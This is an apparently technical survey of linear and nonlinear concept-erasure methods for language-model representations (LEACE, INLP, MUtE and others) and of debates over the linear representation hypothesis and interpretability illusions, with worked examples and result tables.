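Let $u$ be the covariance between the vectors and a binary label. Applying a linear map $P$ to the vectors changes this covariance to $Pu$, so the new vectors are linearly guarded exactly when $Pu = 0$. Many maps meet this condition, including the one that sends every vector to zero. LEACE uses whichever of these maps minimizes the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors.

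Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move a point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But guardedness only fixes which direction the map must delete, and leaves open which subspace the vectors end up in. LEACE uses that freedom. It works in three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors: subtract their average and multiply by $W = S^{-1/2}$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. All coordinates now have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
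2. Remove the whitened covariance direction $Wu$ with an orthogonal projection.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by the inverse of $W$ and add the average back.

As a single formula, for any number of classes,

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{xz}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ holds one covariance vector per class, $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions they span after whitening, and $W^{+}$ is the inverse of $W$, or its nearest equivalent if $W$ has none. With $k$ classes, LEACE removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions. For one binary concept and vectors that already average zero, the formula reduces to

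$$r(x) = \left( I - \frac{u\,u^\top S^{-1}}{u^\top S^{-1} u} \right) x$$

The weights $S^{-1}u$ are the ones least-squares regression uses to predict the label from a vector. LEACE in effect estimates each vector's label this way and subtracts a multiple of $u$ proportional to the estimate.

An example adapted from Belrose and colleagues has two coordinates. Let $x_2$ and the label $z$ be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and let $x_1 = x_2 + z$. Then

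$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $u^\top S^{-1} = (1, -1)$ and $u^\top S^{-1} u = 1$. The map is

$$I - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

LEACE therefore sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, while an orthogonal projection along $u$ sends it to $(0, x_2)$. The table also shows what one round of INLP does to the four possible points.

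| $z$ | Original | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | One round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

LEACE and the orthogonal projection both leave nothing that a linear classifier can use to predict the label, but the mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the projection. The projection removes all of $x_1$, whereas LEACE subtracts only $z$ and keeps the copy of $x_2$ in $x_1$. INLP's classifier learns $x_1 - x_2$, which predicts the label perfectly. Removing that direction leaves the two classes with different averages, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a linear classifier can still predict the label. INLP then needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension.

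The copy of $x_2$ that LEACE preserves is redundant because the second coordinate holds the same number. A new linear classifier, trained with no penalty on large weights, would do equally well after either map. LEACE's smaller change matters when the rest of the model is unchanged, as in amnesic probing, because later layers still receive an $x_1$ similar to the one they were trained on.

### Two earlier routes

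The map to $(0, x_2)$ in the example is Mean Projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed in 2022. Belrose and colleagues point out that it achieves linear guardedness, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues had not proved.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated removal as a game between a classifier with weights $\theta$ and an orthogonal projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions. The classifier tries to make the loss small and the projection tries to make it large:

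$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{P}\, \sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big)$$

The function $g^{-1}$ turns the linear score into a prediction, such as a probability. For linear regression, they found that removing the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the label is an exact solution. INLP starts with the direction of the regression weights instead, which is generally different, so it may remove more directions than necessary. In the example above, the covariance is $(1, 0)$ and the regression weights are $(1, -1)$.

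They had no such formula for classification. Their method there, R-LACE, makes the game easier to solve by allowing mixtures of projections as well as single ones, then alternates small improvements to the classifier and to the projection. Belrose and colleagues found that R-LACE's solutions come very close to those of their own method but take about a hundred times as long to compute.

### One dimension of gender in BERT

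Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies dataset, using BERT's last-layer vector for each whole biography. After LEACE removed one dimension, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE nearly matched this with a small change to the vectors, but INLP did not.

The accuracy of a profession classifier fell slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between its true positive rates for women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between that gap and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

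Most of the improvement in the gap disappeared when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the new vectors. Accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap to 0.158. The smaller gap therefore seems to depend on keeping a classifier trained before the erasure, which relied on a direction that was no longer there. A new classifier can learn to use whatever else distinguishes male and female surgeons. INLP had narrowed the gap further even with a retrained classifier, but it also reduced accuracy much more, so part of its success probably came from the other information it destroyed.

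### Scrubbing every layer

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, removing coarse part-of-speech labels from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for the 18 labels, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left the labels partly readable. Removal with LEACE hardly hurt word prediction until layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11, whereas removal with INLP hurt it most at layer 6. They conclude that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Alternatively, later layers may rebuild the information after an early removal, as Elazar and colleagues had seen, and removal at layer 11 may do the most damage because few layers remain to rebuild it.

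Concept scrubbing removes the concept from every layer to keep later layers from rebuilding it. It works from the first layer up, because changing one layer alters the vectors that all later layers receive. The procedure fits LEACE to the first layer, applies it, runs the altered vectors through to the second layer, fits LEACE again there, and so on to the top. INLP is too destructive for this, because its damage would accumulate until the model produced gibberish.

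They removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models, using about four million word fragments for fitting and as many for testing. The table gives the number of bits used to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an orthogonal projection that also prevents a linear classifier from recovering the labels.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
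|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech in linear form. That seems fair for LLaMA. The scrubbed models did much worse than before but still far better than predictions from word frequencies alone, so they were using context.

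Three of the four Pythia models predicted words less well than word frequencies alone would. A model that had lost only information about grammar should still predict common words such as *the* more often than rare ones. The later layers were probably receiving vectors unlike any in training, in which case the score measures that disruption as well as the loss of grammar. LEACE can also make vectors longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early runs this made the numbers in some models grow to infinity, so the researchers had to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance.

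SAL makes the labels just as unreadable to linear classifiers, so any difference between the two columns must come from what else the methods change. Someone who had used only SAL would have estimated that removing part of speech raises LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits instead of 1.04. The 1.04 figure may also include the effects of other changes. Belrose and colleagues want tests on narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

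### Readers that are not linear

A nonlinear classifier can still distinguish groups whose vectors have equal averages. Suppose men's vectors lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women's near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average zero, so the vectors are linearly guarded and LEACE would not change them. But the product of the two coordinates is positive for men and negative for women.

Real word vectors contain information of this kind, which is why kernel classifiers could still recover gender after a linear removal. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues hoped to find a single kernel whose larger space held all the gender information, so that removing it there would prevent any classifier from recovering gender. They ran R-LACE in that larger space and trained a small network to convert the result back to ordinary word vectors.

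Removal worked moderately well against a classifier with the same kernel and settings. Accuracy fell to 59 per cent for the polynomial kernel, 69 for the RBF kernel and 75 for the Laplace kernel. Changing only the polynomial kernel's settings brought accuracy back to 98 per cent. A network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel was used for the removal. Some of the failure could be due to approximations, both in the larger space and in the translation back, but the results don't support the idea of a single right kernel.

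The same vectors looked much less biased when measured with WEAT. The association between names and the sciences or arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one, and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is infeasible to stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A vector could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, and without the key nobody could find it, let alone delete it and leave the rest intact.

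### When the classifier has more than two answers

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found a flaw in the argument that a language model's output layer cannot bring back a concept that linear classifiers can no longer read. Researchers had assumed this because the layer, which turns the model's last vector into word scores, is linear, but they had not accounted for the nonlinear step of choosing the highest of several scores.

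The assumption is nearly right when a classifier has only two possible answers. A yes-or-no linear classifier draws one flat boundary, so guessing gender from its answer means using that boundary as a gender classifier, which guardedness makes useless. The paper proves a version of this for accuracy. If men and women are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance at predicting gender by more than two percentage points, the shares of men and women who get a "yes" differ by at most four percentage points.

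A linear classifier with four classes is enough to break the protection. In the example with men near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it can identify which quadrant a vector lies in. Two quadrants contain only men and the other two only women, so the quadrant reveals gender, even though no linear classifier could predict gender directly from the vector.

To test whether this is possible with real vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to the BERT biographies. They then trained a classifier with several unnamed classes, chosen to reveal gender as well as possible. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly.

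That classifier had to be built deliberately, and it did not predict professions. In a separate test with pairs of professions, ordinary classifiers leaked little about gender. So the experiment proves that a leak is possible, but not that it is common. The possibility matters for amnesic probing because BERT's output layer, which chooses among thousands of words and has had plenty of training, might still use what a linear removal leaves behind. Unchanged predictions after the removal therefore do not prove that the model was not using the concept.

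### What remains within each diagnosis

LEACE equalizes averages taken over everyone, but a hospital that shares data may care more about differences among patients with the same diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In its scenario, the hospital releases vectors computed from the images so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without.

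This association creates a conflict that no linear eraser can avoid. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs depends on the diagnosis alone. It averages $m_1$ for images with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ for the others, whether or not there is a tube. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{tube}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{no tube}] = (0.88 - 0.11)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Linear guardedness makes the left-hand side zero, so $m_1 = m_0$ and the score is useless. Any linear score that remains useful must differ between images with and without a tube within at least one diagnosis.

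He and colleagues measured both sides of the conflict with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis rather than the overall averages.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting collapsed lungs, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
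| Detecting collapsed lungs, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting tubes within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting tubes within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE made the data much less useful to a linear model. After LEACE, collapsed lungs were harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without, the reverse of the original pattern. The usual checks did not reveal the problem. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and an attacker who did not know the diagnoses reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 achieved by guessing tubes from the diagnosis alone.

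The figure of 0.771 reflects several problems. Much of it comes from nonlinear attackers, and TC-LEACE does no better against them. Some of the linear attacker's 0.606 comes from new data, because LEACE equalises averages exactly only for the images it was fitted to. To isolate the conflict, He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the released vectors. A linear attacker given the diagnoses then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Equalising the wrong averages therefore causes a small leak, and the loss of useful information is the larger effect.

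Both also depend on a strong association. In photographs of faces, where most of the 85 attribute pairs were only weakly related, TC-LEACE's advantage for linear users was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

In amnesic probing, a drop in accuracy may not show that the model was using the erased concept, even though LEACE removes exactly what it should. This follows from the algebra, but He and colleagues do not discuss it. For example, erasing tubes will make a classifier less accurate even if it ignores them and looks only at the lung, because tubes and collapsed lungs tend to occur together. Kumar and colleagues had raised a similar objection to INLP, but their reason was that a trained classifier picks up more than the concept.

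### Keeping the task

The 2025 SPLINCE paper describes a method for removing a concept while preserving the information that a task needs. Like LEACE, SPLINCE sets the covariance with the concept to zero, but it also keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. This is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the task is to predict $x_1$. The covariance of $x_1$ with the vector is $(2, 1)$, which LEACE changes to $(1, 1)$. A map that sends $(1, 0)$ to zero and leaves $(2, 1)$ unchanged must send $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_2, x_2)$. A fixed classifier that reads the first coordinate then gets a signal whose covariance with the task is 2, as it was originally, compared with 1 under LEACE and 0 under the orthogonal projection.

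But all three maps keep only $x_2$, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights will make the same predictions after any of them. The chest X-ray results are consistent with this: SPLINCE and LEACE never differed by more than 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers. SPLINCE can help when the later layers are fixed or the retraining is restricted, but it cannot resolve the conflict over diagnoses. It keeps both the overall guarantee and a useful linear signal, and the algebra shows that keeping both requires a leak within some diagnosis.

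### Erasure beyond linear readers

Making the average vector the same for every class stops only linear classifiers from predicting the class, so newer methods try to match the whole distribution of vectors across classes. LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger introduced in 2025, searches for a projection that does this.

Saillenfest followed it in September 2026 with MUtE, which reshapes the vectors instead of projecting them. A classifier first predicts the gender for each vector. The method then rotates all the vectors, adjusts each coordinate so that the values for each gender follow the same bell curve, and repeats. If the predictions were always right, enough rounds would give the vectors for men and women identical distributions. This guarantee does not hold in practice, because a woman's vector misclassified as a man's gets the adjustments meant for men.

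Neural networks trained to predict gender from the result did no better than always guessing the more common label. The table compares profession predictions from BERT embeddings of biographies after MUtE and after two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. The last column measures how much the distribution of predicted professions differs between men and women.

| | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Difference in predictions |
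|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 0.314 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 0.285 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |

MUtE keeps far more of the useful information than the older methods, but the last column suggests that it doesn't erase gender completely. If the vectors held no information about gender, no classifier could give men and women different predictions on average, and the difference would be close to zero. It is 0.391, still two-thirds of its original size. The profession classifier must be using something related to gender that the gender probes didn't detect, or that was too weak to change which gender they predicted.

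Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October, use a pair of networks. An encoder $e$ compresses a vector, and a decoder $d$ has to rebuild the original from the compressed version together with the concept label $c$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - d(e(x_i), c_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), c)$$

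where HSIC is a measure of dependence that is zero only if the compressed vector and the label are independent. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop it and keep everything else. The researchers prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would stop every reader, linear or not, with no avoidable loss.

Training does not reach that ideal, but the results are the best so far. On BERT biographies, gender accuracy fell to about 56 per cent, which the paper treats as roughly chance, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent. At the same level of erasure, the strongest competitor, Obliviator, had a profession accuracy of 56 per cent, or 61 per cent when it could use the profession labels. With vectors from LLaMA, profession accuracy was about 81 per cent, but gender accuracy was still about 63 per cent.

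The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the vector. Biographies violate this assumption because surgeons are mostly men and nurses mostly women. Simai and colleagues report that small violations do only small harm in a simulation. But when profession and gender are associated, even a perfect eraser is subject to the nonlinear form of the conflict that He and colleagues found in the X-rays. They prove that if vectors are fully independent of an attribute but still carry information about a yes-or-no task associated with it, they must reveal something about the attribute once the answer to the task is known. A vector that reveals nothing about gender by itself may therefore reveal it to someone who already knows whether the biography is a surgeon's.

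## Whether a removable direction is how the model represents gender

LEACE stops linear classifiers from predicting gender from BERT's vectors by removing a single direction. This does not show that BERT stores gender along that direction, because LEACE calculates the direction from labelled examples and would find one for any label whose classes have different average vectors, even a label the model never uses. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store many concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

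Researchers mean different things when they say that a model represents a concept as a direction. Some mean that the differences between paired words, such as *queen* minus *king* and *woman* minus *man*, are parallel. Others mean that a linear probe can read the concept, or that adding a vector to the model's representation changes the concept in its output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how these three ideas are connected.

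### Word pairs, probes and steering

A language model turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $h$. It also has an output vector $\gamma_y$ for each word $y$ that could come next, and it computes

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(h \cdot \gamma_y)$$

This is the skip-gram formula again, except that a network computes $h$ from the whole text.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because no word can make both. Gender has a direction $g$ among the output vectors if the difference within every male and female pair is a positive multiple of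 $g$. For *king* and *queen*, the formula then gives

$$\log \frac{P(\textit{queen} \mid x)}{P(\textit{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot (\gamma_{\textit{queen}} - \gamma_{\textit{king}}) = \alpha\, h \cdot g$$

where the positive number $\alpha$ depends on the pair. So $g$ also works as a linear probe for whether the next word will be male or female. A trained probe might learn to use language as a clue to gender if most French text were about men. Word pairs that differ only in gender do not have this problem.

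Steering gender generally needs a vector other than $g$. Adding $s$ to $h$ changes the log-odds of *queen* over *king* in proportion to $s \cdot g$, and the log-odds of *roi* over *king* in proportion to $s \cdot f$, where $f$ is the direction from English to French. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $f = (1, 1)$. Adding $g$ would also make French words more likely, because $g \cdot f = 1$. Adding $s = (1, -1)$ changes gender without changing language, because $s \cdot g = 1$ and $s \cdot f = 0$.

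### Which directions are perpendicular

In that example, the directions for gender and language are 45 degrees apart, but the angle has no effect on what the model predicts. Park and colleagues point out that training depends only on the dot products between context vectors and output vectors. Anyone can multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the context vectors by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, without changing a single prediction. With

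$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$g$ stays at $(1, 0)$, $f$ moves to $(0, 1)$ and $s$ moves to $(1, 0)$. Gender and language are now perpendicular, and the steering vector for gender is the same as the probe direction.

"Orthogonal" and "project out" therefore depend on the choice of inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, which makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that each concept's probe direction and steering direction then coincide, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. Projecting out gender under this inner product also leaves the directions of separable concepts unchanged, whereas an ordinary projection would have changed $f$ from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$.

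To estimate such an inner product, they assume that one concept's value in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary says nothing about a separable concept's value. Learning that a word is French, for example, should not help anyone guess whether it refers to a woman. Their estimate uses the covariance matrix $C$ of the output vectors over the vocabulary:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top C^{-1} b, \qquad s = C^{-1} g$$

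This amounts to whitening, as in LEACE, but over the vocabulary instead of a sample of texts. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension in the inner product, and Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 for simplicity.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, languages and gender. They had 11 word pairs for gender. They could not use *princess*, because the model splits it into *prin* and *cess* and has no single vector for it. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well the omitted pair lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*.

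Most separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product, while related ones, such as different verb endings, overlapped. The ordinary dot product gave a similar picture in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma-2B. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The objection is a strong one because LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012. The overlaps between related concepts are not clear evidence either, because two differences that share a word will overlap even if the word vectors are random. For example, *accept* is paired with *accepts* for one concept and with *accepted* for another.

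In the steering test, Park and colleagues took 15 phrases that LLaMA-2 completes with *king* and added the gender vector to $h$. *Queen* became more likely relative to *king*, but capitalized *King* did not. After "Long live the", *queen* became the most likely next word and *king* dropped out of the top five. But the model scores each next word by the dot product of $h$ with that word's vector, so the change in the log-odds of *queen* over *king* is exactly $\langle g, \gamma_{\textit{queen}} - \gamma_{\textit{king}} \rangle_C$ times the strength of the steering. The word-pair test uses the same quantity, so the steering result confirms the algebra more than it adds new evidence.

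In a more independent test using Wikipedia text, the direction from French to Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not. There was no matching test with passages about men and women.

The theory covers only the last vector before the output, and Park and colleagues leave the earlier layers to future work. It also needs suitable word pairs, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has none and that a single pair can fit several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar problem with features that have no natural opposite, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to such features, including whether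 a word refers to an animal.

### The same network in other coordinates

The choice of coordinates also affects what happens when a researcher removes a concept from an inner layer. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the next layer computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. Over many texts, both numbers average zero, have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The average difference between texts about women and texts about men points along $(1, 1)$. If we double the second number and halve its weight in the next layer, that layer computes $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is now the doubled number. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the gender direction becomes $(1, 2)$. The table shows the calculation for one text in both versions of the network.

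| | Original | Second number doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Score | 5 | 5 |
| Vector after orthogonal projection | (1, −1) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Score after orthogonal projection | −1 | 0.8 |
| Vector after LEACE | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Score after LEACE | −1 | −1 |

Linear classifiers can't detect gender after either orthogonal projection, yet the network outputs "no" after one and "yes" after the other. With LEACE, the output is the same in both versions. LEACE's map $P$ is computed from the covariance $u$ between the vectors and the label, and the vectors' own covariance matrix $S$. Under a change of coordinates $A$, $u$ becomes $Au$ and $S$ becomes $A S A^\top$. Substituting these gives $A P A^{-1}$, so erasing and then changing coordinates has the same result as changing coordinates and then erasing. LEACE still depends on the texts used to estimate $u$ and $S$, so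 two researchers with different samples will remove somewhat different things.

How freely vectors can be transformed without changing a model's output depends on where they are in the network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Attention compares two sets of vectors, queries and keys, by their dot products. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged, so what the model computes does not determine the angle between two query vectors. The vectors passed from layer to layer also stay the same, so this example does not rule out claims about the angles between them.

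Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is several related claims. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers, but they change differently when the coordinates change. Comparing them therefore requires an inner product, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

### One direction or hundreds

Ravfogel and colleagues described attributes such as gender as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions, because INLP had to remove that many before its classifiers failed to predict the attribute. LEACE removes only one direction, and while both numbers correctly describe what the methods did, neither measures how many dimensions gender occupies.

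Much of the difference arises because INLP removes the direction of a classifier's weights, while LEACE removes the direction of the covariance with the label. In the earlier example with $x_1 = x_2 + z$, these two directions differed, so INLP needed a second round. If the layer had stored $x_1 - x_2$ in place of $x_1$, which loses no information, the first coordinate would have been $z$ itself and INLP would have needed only one round.

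Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove this for a whole family of cases. They take two independent, normally distributed numbers, $S$ and $N$, with a label that depends only on the sign of $S$. The vectors are

$$X_a = (S + aN,\; N)$$

A repeated-removal procedure like INLP, with a least-squares probe, stops after one round if $a = 0$ and after two for any other value of $a$. For $a = 1$, the best linear predictor of the label explains 64 per cent of its variance before any removal and still explains 13 per cent after the first round. But for every value of $a$, a single combination of the coordinates contains all the information about the label, and removing one direction is enough to make the result independent of the label.

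The count can be much further off in larger spaces. Jin and colleagues hid a two-dimensional concept in eight dimensions and stretched the space in 50 random ways at each of four strengths. The count went from two to eight every time. In another test, with probes trained in the usual way, the procedure removed two directions per round for an average of 5.75 rounds, which is more than eleven directions in a space with only four dimensions.

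Limited data can also inflate the apparent number of directions. Jin and colleagues simulated data with 1,024 dimensions in which the label depended on one coordinate, then projected out the difference between the class averages. When they estimated that difference from 100 examples, a new classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.572 when they used 8,000. Most of what remained in the first case was estimation error, but a researcher who saw only that result might conclude that the concept had many more directions.

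If every round uses the covariance of the original vectors to define right angles, the count no longer depends on the coordinates. With a least-squares probe, the first round is then exactly the LEACE map, and the procedure stops after that round for any binary label. Jin and colleagues warn that covariance is still a choice of geometry and has no special connection to meaning.

The single direction that LEACE removes is a poor measure of how many dimensions a model uses to represent gender. A label with two values has only one vector of covariances with the model's representations, so LEACE would remove one direction even if the model stored gender in ten separate clusters or around a curve.

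### Evidence from recent models

Better evidence comes from the shape of the representations and from what happens when researchers change them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) repeated the 2016 analysis of word pairs with contextual vectors from four language models. In all four, the first component explained far more variance than any other, though two components seemed to capture gender better in Mistral-7B.

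*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested whether a gender direction affects the output of models that read images. Projecting it out of the middle layers made the models choose "female" less often when they had to pick a gender. Adding a female direction changed a default answer of "male" to "female", while adding a random vector of the same length did not. So the direction can control the answer, at least in a forced choice, but other directions may also carry gender.

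Some concepts need more than one direction. Models can represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Yao and colleagues cite work in which calculations with days and months depend on a two-dimensional structure that no single direction can replace. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with more than two values, describes a growing body of research on concepts with several dimensions.

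In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), hand-built directions controlled a model's choice between two values no better than random directions. The researchers also trained a subspace of at most four dimensions to change the choice, and it gave complete control. This favours small subspaces over hand-built directions, but training a subspace to change the output may find one that the model doesn't normally use.

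### Control through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network of three hidden units to demonstrate the problem. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so only the third carries information about $x$ to the output.

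The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out the third unit. If we run the network on the input 1 but replace the component along $v$ with its value for the input 5, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the intervention passes that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive, so $v$ only appears to store the input.

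Makelov and colleagues discuss this kind of swap, known as activation patching, but projection can fail in the same way. Projecting $v$ out of $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output is $-1 + 1 = 0$. The same happens for every input, so amnesic probing would indicate that the network depends entirely on a direction that plays no part in its normal computation.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and continues with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model can complete it with *Mary*. It does this by tracking which name came first. They trained a direction so that swapping its value between two sentences would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this in two places in the eighth layer: its MLP, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task,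 and the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, where more than 100 per cent means that on average it preferred the wrong one.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
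| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the MLP direction that the next step does not use, most of the direction's effect vanished. That part cannot influence the output by itself, so it must have been activating something else. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they consider it a genuine representation of the order of the names.

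Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the third hidden unit, which everyone agrees carries the information, fails the same test. The part of its direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 per cent of the effect. Real activations usually vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

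Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. In their replication, the direction in the MLP changed 4 per cent of answers, which they count as finding nothing, while the direction in the residual stream changed 70 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had a second example, about recalling facts, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may do no more than produce one particular answer.

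The reply shows that the test alone cannot identify an illusion. It does not explain why changing one direction within the MLP moved the model's preference by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the entire MLP moved it slightly the other way. That comparison, which doesn't require splitting the direction into parts, is good evidence that the MLP was not passing on the order of the names. The same check would help with gender. If replacing a whole component has no effect on a model's answers but changing one direction within it does, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction to produce those answers.

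### Hidden or erased

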